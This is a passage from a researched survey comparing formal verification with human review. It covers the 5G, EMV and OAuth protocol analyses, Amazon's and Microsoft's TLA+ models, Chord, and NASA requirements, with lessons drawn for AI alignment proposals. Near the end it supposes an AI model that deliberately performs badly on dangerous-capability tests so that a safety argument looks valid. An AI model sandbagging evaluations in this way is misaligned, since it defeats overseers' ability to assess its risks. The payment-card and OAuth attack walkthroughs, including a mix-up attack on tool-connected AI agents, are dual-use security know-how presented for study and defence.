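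A different attack lets someone track a phone by recording a challenge sent to it and later replaying that challenge to phones nearby. The target phone returns an error indicating that its counter is out of step, while any other phone returns an error indicating that the challenge is not authentic, so the attacker can tell whether the target is present. 3GPP had asked for protection only against attackers who listen without transmitting, so the protocol meets its stated goal. Basin and colleagues argue that this goal is too weak, because people had already built fake 4G base stations from freely available hardware and software.

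Researchers had described a version of this attack on 3G in 2012. A short formal proof in 3GPP's 2001 analysis of the 3G protocol had missed it. The proof, written in an extended form of BAN logic, assumed that the counters were always synchronized, which removed the revealing error message from the model.

Basin said in a 2019 talk, *Security Protocols Model Checking Standards*, that preventing the tracking would take a major redesign and that discussions with 3GPP about possible fixes were continuing. Researchers were still proposing replacements in 2025, including one in *Active Attack Resilience in 5G*.

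### Card payments

EMV, the standard for chip cards, dates from the mid-1990s. More than 9 billion cards used it when Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo modelled it in Tamarin for *The EMV Standard* (2020). They spent more than six months of full-time work describing and modelling the specification, which ran to over 2,000 pages, and used records of over 30 real transactions to settle what ambiguous passages meant.

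EMV offers many options for checking the card, checking the cardholder and approving the payment, so the team analysed 40 configurations separately. Eight did not apply, and only nine of the other 32 satisfied every property in the team's main results, though many of the failures would be hard to exploit or earn a thief very little.

The most serious failure concerned Visa's contactless payments. For an expensive purchase, the card sends the terminal a two-byte field that determines how to check the cardholder, such as by asking for a PIN or accepting a fingerprint or face check already done on the customer's phone. In the common configuration, no signature or other cryptographic check protects this field. A thief can hold one phone near a stolen card and another near the terminal, with an app relaying messages between them. The app changes two bits, one to cancel the PIN request and one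 to report that a phone has already checked the customer. A cashier would see only a customer paying by phone. The team tried this with their own cards in real shops, including a payment of about $190 at a staffed till.

The team notified Visa in April 2020. They proposed a fix that needed new software in payment terminals but no new cards. The terminal would require the card to sign the relevant data and would then check the signature. EMV already allowed this, but none of the more than ten live terminals they tested did it. In 2021 the security journalist Paganini reported that Visa had not yet fixed the problem.

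*SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless cards by Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), suggests that one reason for such delays may be that rejecting honest customers can cost payment companies more than accepting some fraudulent payments. A formal analysis can show that a property fails, but not whether the company will consider the repair worth its cost.

Formal analysis was also not solely responsible for exposing Visa's PIN problem. At a security conference in 2019, Leigh-Anne Galloway and Tim Yunusov had presented a similar attack, which also changed the terminal's own request for a cardholder check. The Tamarin model could not find their version because it followed EMV's general specification. Under that specification, the card computes a check value over data that includes the request, so changing the request should make the payment fail. The Visa cards in use computed a proprietary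 check value that left the request out.

An earlier model did not reveal an attack that was already public. In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues showed how to use a stolen chip card with any PIN. The following year Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll modelled EMV in ProVerif, but in their model the terminal always chose the same kind of PIN check and the card always waited for it. In the attack, the card proceeds as if no PIN check is taking place, which could not happen in their model.

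The 2020 analysis proved that Mastercard's most common kind of contactless transaction was secure. Within a year the same team had bypassed the PIN on Mastercard cards. *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, by Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, describes how to make a terminal treat a Mastercard as a Visa card, after which the earlier Visa attack works. Mastercard fixed this in 2021, according to Paganini. *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs* (2023) presented another bypass, which works because terminals don't always decline a payment when the card's signature fails to verify. If the 2020 proof is correct, both attacks must depend on behaviour that its model left out. That model included a card, a terminal and a bank, but no separate payment network, which may explain why it missed the confusion between brands.

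Hofmeier and colleagues conclude that finding attacks on EMV takes both formal analysis and tests on live systems.

### OAuth and the audience injection attack

OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one website access to data held by another without sharing a password. Earlier formal models of it left out many features of the web. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) used a far more detailed model, with proofs written by hand. Fett and colleagues ruled out known attacks by assuming that everyone followed published security advice. They found four new attacks while trying to prove OAuth secure, then proved a repaired version secure. The attacks also worked on OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

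In *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*, Jones (2026) credits this line of work with prompting the first OAuth Security Workshop. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes OpenID Connect, now commissions Ralf Küsters' group in Stuttgart to formally analyse its main specifications. These specifications include both versions of FAPI, a stricter form of OAuth for banking and other sensitive data. The group analysed FAPI 2.0 while the foundation's committee was still drafting it, so the committee could add fixes directly to the draft.

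In mid-2024 the group analysed a draft of another specification, OpenID Federation, and found a flaw that also affected standards already in use. An app often proves its identity to a server by signing a short credential. The credential contains the app's ID and an "audience" field naming the intended server. This field is meant to stop a server that receives the credential from using it elsewhere.

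*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest server can defeat this protection. For example, a budgeting app might connect to two banks, one honest and one dishonest, and use the same signing key with both.

1. The app registers with the honest bank and receives an ID, which is not secret.
2. The app registers with the rogue bank, which deliberately assigns it the same ID.
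3. The rogue bank publishes a list of its web addresses. As its token endpoint, the address where apps collect permission to use an account, it lists the honest bank's token endpoint.
4. The app prepares a credential for the rogue bank. It follows a common practice and puts the bank's published token endpoint in the audience field, so the credential now names the honest bank.
5. The app sends the credential to another of the rogue bank's addresses, such as the one for cancelling permissions.
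6. The rogue bank presents the credential to the honest bank. The signature, ID and audience are all correct, so the honest bank accepts the rogue bank as the app.

The rogue bank can now start a request in the app's name. If a customer of the honest bank approves the request, believing it comes from the app, the rogue bank gets access to the account. The attack depends on step 5, because a credential sent to the listed token endpoint would go straight to the honest bank.

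The designers had followed Abadi and Needham's advice to name the intended recipient, but they mistakenly let the recipient supply the name. At least six published standards allowed or encouraged apps to use the token endpoint this way. Each standard looks reasonable by itself, and the attack appears only when someone considers several of them together and includes a malicious server that gives a false address for itself.

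The IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-04* (2025) record that RFC 7523, one of the main standards involved, did not define the audience well. The vulnerability record *CVE-2025-27371*, published by INCIBE, also describes the problem as an ambiguity and rates its severity as medium. But apps could follow the standards and still be vulnerable, so developers had to treat the ambiguity as a security hole. According to Jones's blog, *self-issued*, the people who wrote the affected specifications first discussed the problem privately, then warned affected parties and developers, and later informed the IETF working group and the public. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* credits the Stuttgart researchers with the discovery.

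The recommended fix is for apps to put only the server's verified identifier in the audience field. Servers that follow the existing rules need no change, but some servers accept only their token endpoint as the audience. Apps that connect to those servers need another defence, preferably a separate key for each server. In July 2026, two years after the analysis, the IETF's updated advice was still a draft.

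The same draft covers a newer attack on services that connect one account to many outside tools, as some AI agents do. A malicious tool sends the user to an honest tool's login server, and the service then gives the resulting login code to the malicious tool. Würtele and colleagues call this a generalization of the "mix-up" attack, one of the flaws that the formal analysis of OAuth exposed a decade earlier. The existing defences against mix-up still work under certain conditions, but they rely on the service tracking which login server it is using. A service that lets the public add tools must also track which tool started the login.

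### The cost of repairs before and after release

Analysts working on drafts could often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of text. The TLS working group changed what a client signs before anyone relied on the feature, whereas the audience injection flaw led to years of coordination between standards bodies, server operators and app developers.

The difficulty of repairing a flaw seems to depend mainly on how many other systems rely on the faulty part. Finding the flaw early does not always make the repair easy, because a new standard may have reused that part from an old one. Basin and colleagues reported the 5G tracking attack before the worldwide commercial launch planned for 2020, but the protocol had inherited its counters and error messages from 3G. Visa's problem was discovered late, yet fixing it required only a software update to terminals.

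Basin argued in his 2019 talk that committees should develop a formal model alongside a standard and check each revision against it. The 5G billing flaw supports this, because it appeared between two drafts. Writing the proof strategies for 5G AKA took several person-months, but rerunning the whole analysis in Tamarin then took only about five hours.

Only the Visa attack was demonstrated in shops. The 5G billing flaw and the two gaps in PQXDH were omissions that a builder might or might not have filled safely. Formal analysis of an alignment scheme that exists only as a written proposal would probably find mostly omissions like these. They are still worth finding because a developer would have to fill them somehow.

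### Which properties researchers check

These standards are well known partly because researchers found flaws in them, so they cannot show how often formal analysis finds flaws. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviews a broader sample of 53 studies that used ProVerif or Tamarin, published between January 2022 and April 2025. It records which properties the studies checked but not how many of the studies found a flaw, so it cannot show the rate either.

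| Group of properties | Times checked |
|---|---|
| Authentication | 38 |
| Confidentiality | 35 |
| Privacy | 31 |
| Integrity | 23 |
| Accountability | 7 |

One study can count several times in this table. The broad groups also hide how rarely researchers check some of the stronger properties. Only five studies are listed for injective agreement, the strongest form of authentication in the review, which requires each completed run to match exactly one run by the other party. Seven are listed for unlinkability, which the 5G tracking attack violates, and two for whether a protocol can recover after an attacker steals its secrets.

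Accountability means that if someone breaks the rules, others can establish who did it. Tudorache and colleagues rate it the hardest of the five groups to verify, with the least standardized definitions. They suggest that researchers seldom check it because they would have to model the evidence and the judge who evaluates it, as well as the messages. Alignment schemes such as debate also depend on a judge who weighs evidence from parties that may be dishonest, so the kind of property these schemes most need is the kind that protocol researchers have the least experience checking.

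## Formal models of designs in industry

Cloud services can lose data through crashes and delayed messages, even when no one attacks them. Several companies have formally modeled the designs of their cloud services after their own engineers had reviewed them, in some cases after months of testing.

### Amazon Web Services

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) list six components that Amazon engineers specified in TLA+ or in PlusCal, a notation that looks more like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. A TLA+ specification defines the states a system may start in and the steps it can take from each state.

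| Component | Lines of specification | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and others in proposed optimizations |
| S3 storage: background redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB database: replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs, with traces of up to 35 steps |
| EBS virtual disks: volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
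| Lock manager: lock-free data structure | 223 | No bugs, but they missed one because they did not check liveness |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and proof that an optimization was safe within the model |

The engineers listed ten bugs in about 3,000 lines, with at least one bug in five of the six components. That yield looks high, but they chose which results to list. They had used TLA+ on ten systems by then, and Amazon Web Services (2023) later reported finding more than 100 TLA+ models in a search of its code. The six published results don't show how many of those models revealed no bugs.

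One S3 algorithm, apparently the one that redistributes data, allows a more direct comparison between formal specification and review. It had a known bug that had passed several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. When he added a fix that his team had already designed and reviewed to the specification, the checker found a different sequence of events that caused the same problem. The reviewers had missed this sequence even though they knew exactly which failure the fix had to prevent.

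But testing had found the original bug, so it doesn't support the article's broad claim that formal methods find bugs that engineers can't find with any other technique they know.

Chris Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff independently specified another algorithm in quite different styles and both found the same bug, so that finding did not depend on one person's way of modelling the design.

### A failure that takes 35 steps

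If only two things could happen at each of the 35 steps in the DynamoDB failure, there would be 2^35, or about 34 billion, possible sequences, and a reviewer who considered one every second would need more than a thousand years. Real systems have more than two possibilities at each step. A model checker can handle this many sequences because many of them lead to the same state, which it examines only once. Even with that saving, Tim Rath ran the model checker on a cluster of ten machines.

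Reviewers' usual method leads them away from rare failures. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers first design for the case in which nothing fails, then draw on experience to think of what could go wrong. They almost always stop well before considering "extremely rare" combinations of events.

By 2013, Amazon's S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests per second. At that rate, a combination of events that causes a failure once in a trillion requests does so every ten or eleven days on average.

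### Amazon's later experience

In 2015 Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers from entry level up had learned TLA+ and got useful results within two or three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that as formal methods spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with TLA+, apparently because it resembles mathematics more than programming. The early users were probably unusually keen, so their results may overstate what an average team would achieve.

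Many Amazon teams now use P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. One team used it when changing S3 so that anyone reading data after an update would see the new version. The P model helped the team remove several design bugs early, but Brooker and Desai give no bug count for this or any other system. They do report that models of how the Aurora database commits transactions helped engineers cut a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without weakening any safety property.

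Both accounts describe a kind of failure that these models handle badly. When a server briefly slows, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests, which adds load and slows the server further. The design's logic is intact and requests may eventually get answers, but customers cannot use the service. Brooker and Desai rank such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages, and Amazon increasingly studies them with simulations.

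### Chord and its claimed proof

Newcombe became interested in formal methods after reading Pamela Zave's analysis of Chord, a protocol designed by researchers. Chord is more like an alignment scheme than Amazon's systems are, because its designers published it with a written argument that it worked.

Chord lets many computers share a large table of data with no central machine in charge. The 2001 paper that introduced it listed "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features. The paper was the fourth-most-cited in computer science for several years and won a test-of-time award in 2011.

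Each computer in the network, called a member, has a number. The members form a ring in numerical order, with the highest number followed by the lowest. Every member keeps a pointer to its successor, the next member in the ring, and a short list of further successors as backups. Members can join or fail at any time, so the ring is often imperfect. Chord's designers promised that once members stop joining and failing, the protocol will eventually repair the ring so that every member can reach every other.

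*Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) models the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, a specification language that suits networks of pointers. Alloy's analyser checks every case up to a small size, here five to eight members. Zave kept the designers' assumptions, including the generous one that a member never fails if its failure would leave another member with no working successor in its list.

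The designers had claimed that seven properties were invariants, meaning that they hold at every moment, but none of them does. The protocol can eventually repair violations of three of these properties, but a violation of any of the other four can cut members off permanently.

Zave's smallest counterexample starts with a ring of two members, 25 and 60. Each stores two pointers, the first to its successor and the second to its successor's successor, which in a ring of two is the member itself.

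| Stage | Successors listed by 25 | Successors listed by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The ring has two members | 60, then 25 | 25, then 60 |
| 31 and 19 join | 31, then 25 | 19, then 60 |
| 31 and 19 fail, and the old members update | 25 | 60 |

When members 31 and 19 join, the old members adopt them as first successors but have not yet refreshed their second pointers. Both newcomers then fail. Each old member follows the protocol and promotes its second pointer, which points to itself, so it becomes its own successor. The network has split into two rings of one member each, and neither has a pointer to the other. The designers' assumption allowed these failures because each member counted as its own working backup.

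Anyone can follow this example on paper, yet Chord had been famous for about a decade before Zave reported it. Basin and colleagues attribute her results to automated checking, but by her own account the tool played a smaller part. Alloy's analyser could search only sequences of fewer than five events, while a typical counterexample took about 20. Zave used the analyser to find single steps that broke a proposed invariant. She then worked backward by hand to find a sequence leading to the failure, and the analyser confirmed that the sequence was possible.

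Some problems were visible before any automated checking. The original proofs contained undefined terms and unstated assumptions, and Zave had to reformulate the invariants before she could write them in Alloy. A sceptical referee could have noticed that one of the invariants, which required a path between any two members, fails whenever a newcomer is not yet fully linked into the ring.

Researchers disagree about how much the flaws matter in practice. David Wetherall, who wrote the journal's public review of Zave's paper, noted that working systems have to survive worse failures and may have other ways to repair a broken ring. Other critics called the flaws obvious or extremely unlikely to cause trouble. Zave later replied that some implementations still contained them. She also pointed to reports of unreliable Chord systems, but did not trace any of them to these flaws.

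### Correcting Chord

*Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) presents a corrected protocol that Zave considered as efficient as the original. Members now refresh their whole list of successors when they adopt a new successor, and check that a machine is working before they point to it.

The network also has to start with more members. If each list holds r successors, the network needs at least r + 1 members that no member's list skips over. With lists of two, it needs at least three, which rules out the starting position in the example above. The original protocol started with a single member, a flaw that Zave had not reported in 2012.

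Zave based her proof on an invariant consisting of this minimum and the requirement that every list contain a working member. It looks nothing like the seven invariants the designers had claimed. She wrote the proof by hand for networks of any size and used Alloy to check its steps for networks of up to nine members. She writes that without the model, one wastes too much time trying to prove things that are false. In *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), she reported that modelling the original protocol and checking its claims had not been difficult, but that refining the protocol and proving it correct had been.

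The corrected version of Chord still had problems. In *Analyzing the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol* (2018), Brunel, Chemouil and Tawa rebuilt the model in a language that can directly express what must eventually happen. Their tool took seconds to find a case in which the ring never fully recovers. One member keeps a backward pointer to a dead neighbour. A second member asks the first for a better successor, learns of this neighbour, finds that it is dead and gives up. This repeats forever, and nothing prompts the first member to correct its pointer.

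In Zave's 2016 description, however, a member notifies its successor after every such attempt, whatever the result. That should break the loop, so the fault may have been in the formal model rather than the written design. Brunel and colleagues also found that Zave's invariant, although true, was too weak to prove the protocol correct. They report that she confirmed the problems they found in her model and her hand-written proof. Their repair makes members periodically clear pointers to dead neighbours, as the original Chord had done. A later paper, *Mechanically Verifying the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol*, addresses the same property using machine-checked proof.

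### Checking code against a specification at Microsoft

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) keeps tamper-proof records by copying each transaction to several machines. The machines agree on the order of transactions using a protocol adapted from Raft, a published protocol, but Microsoft changed so much that nobody had proved the result correct.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports that a TLA+ specification helped the team find six subtle bugs in the framework's design and code before they could affect customers. The framework already had extensive tests, including 13 hand-written scenarios with deliberate faults. Searching every state of the model took too long for routine use, so the team mostly relied on random exploration within a time limit.

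The team also compared the specification with the program. They made the program log its main events during tests, then checked whether the specification allowed each recorded sequence. This exposed a serious safety bug in how the leading machine advances its record of committed transactions when another machine rejects an update. The team then extended the specification to cover how machines retire and wrote new tests. These exposed a serious liveness bug in which a machine retired too early. Amazon built a similar tool for P in 2023.

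A mismatch could also mean that the specification was wrong. Setting up these comparisons took about two engineer-months, and Howard and colleagues changed the main specification 107 times in the process. Some of those changes added detail rather than correcting mistakes, but the total is still evidence that a first model can be far from the system it describes.

Specifications written by AI need the same scrutiny. In 2025 Brooker and Desai expected language models to help developers write formal models soon, but they gave no figures for how often the resulting specifications would be wrong. One danger is a vacuous specification, in which a property holds only because nothing in the model could violate it. If machines in a model never fail, for example, the design will pass any test of how it recovers from failure. Brunel and colleagues guarded against this by checking that every branch of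 every action in their model could occur. Comparing a specification with logs can catch further errors, but an alignment scheme that exists only on paper has no logs.

### What writing and checking each contributed

None of these teams gives a complete count of the flaws it found by writing a specification and those it found by checking one. At Amazon, the model checker found the data-loss bug in DynamoDB and both bugs in S3's network algorithm. A later specification by Munteanu revealed no bugs, but writing it exposed several important ambiguities in an algorithm's documentation. Brooker and Desai say that writing specifications gave engineers a deeper understanding of their protocols, and that checking them gave engineers the confidence to try bolder optimizations.

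At Nortel, by contrast, just writing the formal model exposed dozens of errors, probably because the modellers started from vague prose. Rath's informal proofs had already removed several bugs from DynamoDB's design, so the remaining flaws were more likely to require an automated search.

These reports show that formal modeling can reveal serious flaws in designs that competent engineers have reviewed and tested. They don't show how often it does, because adopters choose what to publish. They also lack a control group. Amazon's engineers might have found some of the ten bugs in the table if they had spent the same weeks on further review or testing. The 35-step trace and the failed S3 fix are the best evidence that they would have missed others.

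Industrial users of formal methods seldom report the bugs their checks miss, but Intel does in an account in the TLA⁺ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*. Intel reports no bugs on finished chips in the protocols that keep processors' copies of data consistent. In the other areas its engineers had checked early in the design, one bug reached a finished chip. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected part would never interact with certain protocols.

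## Comparisons with human inspection

The fairest way to compare formal analysis with informal review is to apply both to the same document. Researchers working for the US Navy and NASA did this in the 1990s with software requirements, which are written before the program and state what it must do.

### The A-7 flight program

The requirements for the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft, consisted largely of tables in a notation called SCR. Before the Navy published a revised edition, two teams reviewed it carefully, one of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and one of engineers who maintained the flight program. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes what an automatic checker then found in the same tables. Labaw had been on one of the review teams.

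The checker looks for missing cases, where a table gives no answer for a situation, and nondeterminism, where a table gives two different answers for the same situation. Neither check requires any knowledge of aircraft.

In 36 of the smaller tables, the checker reported 19 faults. Two were false alarms, and the other 17 were missing cases. Sixteen of the missing cases came from three oversights. Nine entries left out the third possible value of one variable, four left out some submodes of a test mode, and three still used an old list of three steering phases after the revision had added a fourth.

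Heitmeyer and colleagues plausibly explain why the reviewers overlooked the missing cases. To notice one, a reader has to know every value that a variable can take, and the document listed those values elsewhere or not at all. Two conflicting entries are easier to spot because both are in the table.

That advantage disappears when the table is 14 pages long. Three much larger tables, with 700 rows in all, describe how the program moves among its 48 modes. The checker reported 57 cases of nondeterminism in them, although a few probably involve events that cannot happen. In one case, if the Doppler radar comes on between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude and a few other conditions hold, the program could switch to either of two modes. The checker had to compare 4,319 pairs of rows to find these conflicts. A reviewer who spent a minute on each pair would need 72 hours, whereas the checker finished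 all its work on the A-7 tables in about four minutes.

Many of the conflicts were already in the prose documents from which the Navy had partly derived the tables. Rewriting the prose in an exact notation had not exposed them, and neither had two reviews of the result, so finding this kind of fault took an exhaustive check.

The study does not show that the checker was better than the reviewers overall. Nobody counted the errors the reviewers removed before the checker ran, and the checker could not have found most kinds of error. If an author had written 70 degrees where the aircraft needed 75, the table could still have been complete and free of conflicts.

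A checker may also help reviewers find errors that it cannot detect itself. Heitmeyer and colleagues quote David Parnas, a software engineer, on the certification of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, where reviewers checked similar tables by hand. He observed that they spent too much time and energy on simple properties, which distracted them from harder questions about safety.

### NASA's trials on spacecraft

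The A-7 requirements were already close to a formal notation, so checking them took little effort. Most alignment proposals exist only as prose, so NASA's trials are a closer comparison. In the mid-1990s, specialists in formal methods translated parts of the requirements for the Space Shuttle, the International Space Station and the Cassini probe to Saturn into formal languages. Meanwhile, the projects' own analysts reviewed the requirements in the usual way.

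| Requirements | Issues from the formal work | Issues already found informally |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: satellite navigation (one function, first pass) | 30 | 4 |
| Shuttle: response to engine failures | 19 | 1 |
| Cassini: fault protection | 37 | No count |
| Space station: general approach to faults | 15 | No count, but developers had begun asking similar questions |
| Space station: faults on the main communications bus | 4 major and some minor | 1 of the 4 major |

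The most striking result, in the first row, comes from *Formalizing Space Shuttle Software Requirements* (Crow and Di Vito, 1996). NASA was adding GPS to the Shuttle, and its existing review process had found only 4 of the 30 issues that turned up during formalization, including one of the seven that the project graded as major. The 30 exclude any issues that the ordinary reviewers found and the formal work missed, so the figures cannot show which method found more. The comparison also came early in a series of inspections of the GPS requirements that lasted about six months, and later inspections would almost certainly have caught many of the other 26.

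*Formalizing New Navigation Requirements for NASA's Space Shuttle* (Di Vito, 1996) gives a fuller count of 86 issues from two functions and three inspections.

| Severity | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| High major | Programmers cannot implement the requirement | 1 |
| Low major | The requirement does not say what its author intended | 10 |
| High minor | Supporting material is wrong or confusing | 65 |
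| Low minor | The document needs small changes | 10 |

Of the 86 issues, 72 were inconsistent interfaces, such as an input missing from a table or a variable with two names. Di Vito accepts that simpler techniques could have found many of them. The specialists had not yet tried to prove anything about GPS, and they noticed most of the errors while writing the specification or preparing to write it. Crow and Di Vito add that the more serious errors often went unnoticed until the software checked whether each operation suited the type of data it was given, which revealed slips such as a missing subscript.

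The result in the second row of the first table is less favourable. The specialists modelled the Shuttle's response to losing its main engines and found 19 issues. Ten concerned terminology, and only one was a logical error, which the ordinary process had also found. Some of the issues that most interested the specialists mattered little to the project. For instance, they found that the software might calculate a manoeuvre twice, but this was not a concern because the Shuttle's computers had about half their capacity to spare.

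An attempted proof revealed one important flaw in requirements that NASA considered mature. The Shuttle's Jet Select function chooses which thrusters to fire. Crow and Di Vito report that the team set out to prove about a dozen properties that engineers expected it to have, including that it never chooses a failed thruster. They could not prove that property because the requirements allowed Jet Select to choose one. The property is easy to state in English, so the reviewers presumably knew that they wanted it, but they lacked a reliable way to check it against about 70 pages of tables and low-level diagrams.

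### A condition that could never be true

The best example of a flaw that ordinary reading would probably miss comes from the requirements for the space station's communications bus. *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, by Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, describes 15 pages of requirements for detecting and repairing faults on the bus. An independent team was already reviewing them but found the prose hard to read. One requirement joins so many conditions with "and" and "or" that four people who each turned it into a table produced four tables with different meanings.

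The software was supposed to try one repair after another. Before trying the next one, it would check whether it had tried the last one "in the previous processing frame", a frame being one short cycle of the program. But it also had to wait for each repair to take effect, and then detect errors in two consecutive frames before acting again. By that time, the last repair was always more than one frame in the past, so the condition could never be true.

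Each of these rules looks sensible alone, and the conflict appears only when the timing is followed through several cycles, as a model checker did. Easterbrook and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would have found the more serious problems at this stage without formal methods. But the reviewers had already noticed one of the four major problems, a missing order among the repairs, and the developers had fixed it before the formal study reported it.

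The Cassini results look more like those for the engine failures. Lutz and Ampo (1994), in *Experience Report*, analysed about 85 pages of requirements and sorted their 37 issues by type:

- 11 undocumented assumptions, almost all of them correct;
- 10 unusual or borderline cases that the requirements did not cover properly;
- 9 inconsistencies or missing links between documents;
- 6 uses of imprecise terms;
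- 1 logical error.

The logical error was that a low-priority request for help might wait forever if more urgent requests kept arriving. Lutz and Ampo first suspected this while reading the requirements closely, then confirmed it by disproving a formal statement. Some of the other issues could still have mattered. For example, one document treated any fault detected during the response to an earlier fault as only a symptom of the earlier one, but a more detailed document required the software to drop its response if a more urgent fault appeared.

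### Fresh readers or formal methods?

In these NASA trials, the specialists were outsiders who spent a long time with the documents. The Cassini work took about 12 person-months, or one person-month for every seven pages, though much of that went into learning the proof software. Easterbrook and colleagues write that the specialists "questioned everything" because they did not share the authors' assumptions, and that this dialogue exposed many minor problems. The outsiders also raised false issues through misunderstanding, and the authors had to filter these out.

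As at Nortel, it is hard to separate the effect of formal methods from the effect of a second, slower reading. Such a reading would probably have caught many of the undocumented assumptions and confusing terms. It seems less likely to have caught the impossible timing condition, and even less likely to have covered all 4,319 pairs of rows in the A-7 tables.

Formal analysis therefore seems to have had its clearest advantage where a reviewer would have had to check a simple rule in many cases or follow a process through many steps. An alignment proposal of a few pages may give a reviewer few cases to check or steps to follow until someone works out its rules in detail.

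### A student experiment and an air-traffic system

An experiment could settle the question better by giving similar groups the same task and varying only the method. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported on 17 student teams that wrote programs to simulate elevators. Six teams had studied formal methods and wrote formal specifications, and all six of their programs passed every test. The other eleven teams had not, and five of their programs passed every test. If the six failures had been distributed at random among the 17 programs, all six would have fallen in the second group about 4% of the time.

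In *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, Berry and Tichy (2003) offer better explanations than chance. Students had volunteered for the formal methods courses, which meant taking an extra class and a harder version of another. Sobel and Clarkson had matched the groups on a college entrance test, but that test would not show who was more motivated. When students later answered sample questions from a graduate entrance exam in computer science, the formal methods group got 36% more right than the average final-year student. Berry and Tichy doubt that the training alone could have improved general analytical skill so much.

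The other eleven teams left almost no record of their designs, so they may have started programming without planning. In that case, the experiment compared formal planning with no planning, and a careful informal design might have worked just as well.

In *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, Sobel and Clarkson (2003) replied that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that others were inherent in educational experiments. A university can't easily force randomly chosen students to take additional courses, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that the stronger students chose the harder courses. To avoid this problem, Berry and Tichy suggested teaching formal methods to everyone, then randomly assigning teams to a formal or an informal version of the task just before they begin.

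In 1997, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton studied professional work instead, examining the records of an air-traffic information system whose developers had used formal methods for some parts. The system was very reliable, but the developers had also tested it thoroughly, and Pfleeger and Hatton could not establish how much of the reliability came from the formal methods. Berry and Tichy call the results inconclusive.

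Both studies examined whether people who use formal methods produce better software, but software quality also depends on who those people are and how well they test. Neither study compared formal analysis with review of the same design.

### What users say

Surveys cover many more projects but rely on the judgment of the people involved. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues published a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Of the respondents who reported an effect on quality, the great majority reported an improvement.

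This is good evidence that many professionals found the methods worthwhile, but weak evidence of how many flaws they would have missed without them. As in Amazon's reports, people were judging a method they had chosen, and teams that had given up on it were probably less likely to answer. Woodcock and colleagues regarded the lack of solid evidence on costs and benefits as a weakness of the field.

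The evidence has not improved much since then. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) write that strong evidence for the usefulness of formal methods is scarce, largely anecdotal and rarely based on comparisons. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), an overview that argues for teaching formal methods to all computer scientists, still relies partly on testimonies from industrial users.

### Formalizing safety arguments

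Before regulators allow a railway signal or an aircraft system into service, they may ask its developers for a safety argument. This document sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that is supposed to show from the evidence that the system is safe enough. Developers usually write the reasoning in prose or draw it as a diagram, and experts review it. Some computer scientists have proposed writing it in formal logic so that software can check it.

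John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made the best-known case for formalizing safety arguments. A reviewer of a long safety argument has to judge both whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Rushby proposed having software check the second so that people could concentrate on the first. Reviewers could also remove or weaken a premise and see at once whether the conclusion still followed.

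In 2015 Patrick Graydon surveyed the proposals for formal safety arguments and asked what evidence supported their claimed benefits. He concluded that it was unclear whether formalization would improve safety arguments, or whether any improvement would be worth the cost. Formalization could also do harm, because fewer people can read formal logic and those excluded may include the experts who know the system best. He called for experiments to settle the question.

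The A-7 study gives Rushby's division of labour some support, since software handled thousands of tedious comparisons that people had done badly. But the reasoning in a safety argument is often much shorter than those tables, and the argument's weak points are more likely to be in its premises, so Graydon's doubts seem justified on that point.

The same disagreement applies to prose arguments that an AI system is safe. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it failed every test of the relevant skills. The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, such as that the tests brought out everything the model can do, and anyone formalizing the argument has to add one. Software can then confirm that the argument is valid, but not that the new premise is true. The premise would be false if the model deliberately performed badly on the tests.

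Formalization would be useful here mainly because it exposes the missing premise, much as it exposed 11 undocumented assumptions in the Cassini requirements. A careful human reviewer could also spot the missing premise, and perhaps an AI reviewer could too. To measure the difference, researchers could plant flaws in a safety argument and randomly assign reviewers to read either a prose version or a formal one. The formal version might help reviewers notice hidden premises, or it might make them less critical because they would know that a program had already accepted the argument.

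## Published proofs checked by machine

Mathematics is a cleaner test of informal review than spacecraft requirements are. Referees accept a proof, and someone later formalizes it by rewriting it for a proof assistant such as Lean. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) notes that the mathematical literature occasionally contains wrong proofs, sometimes of wrong statements, and that large audiences have overlooked mistakes even in important results by respected authors.

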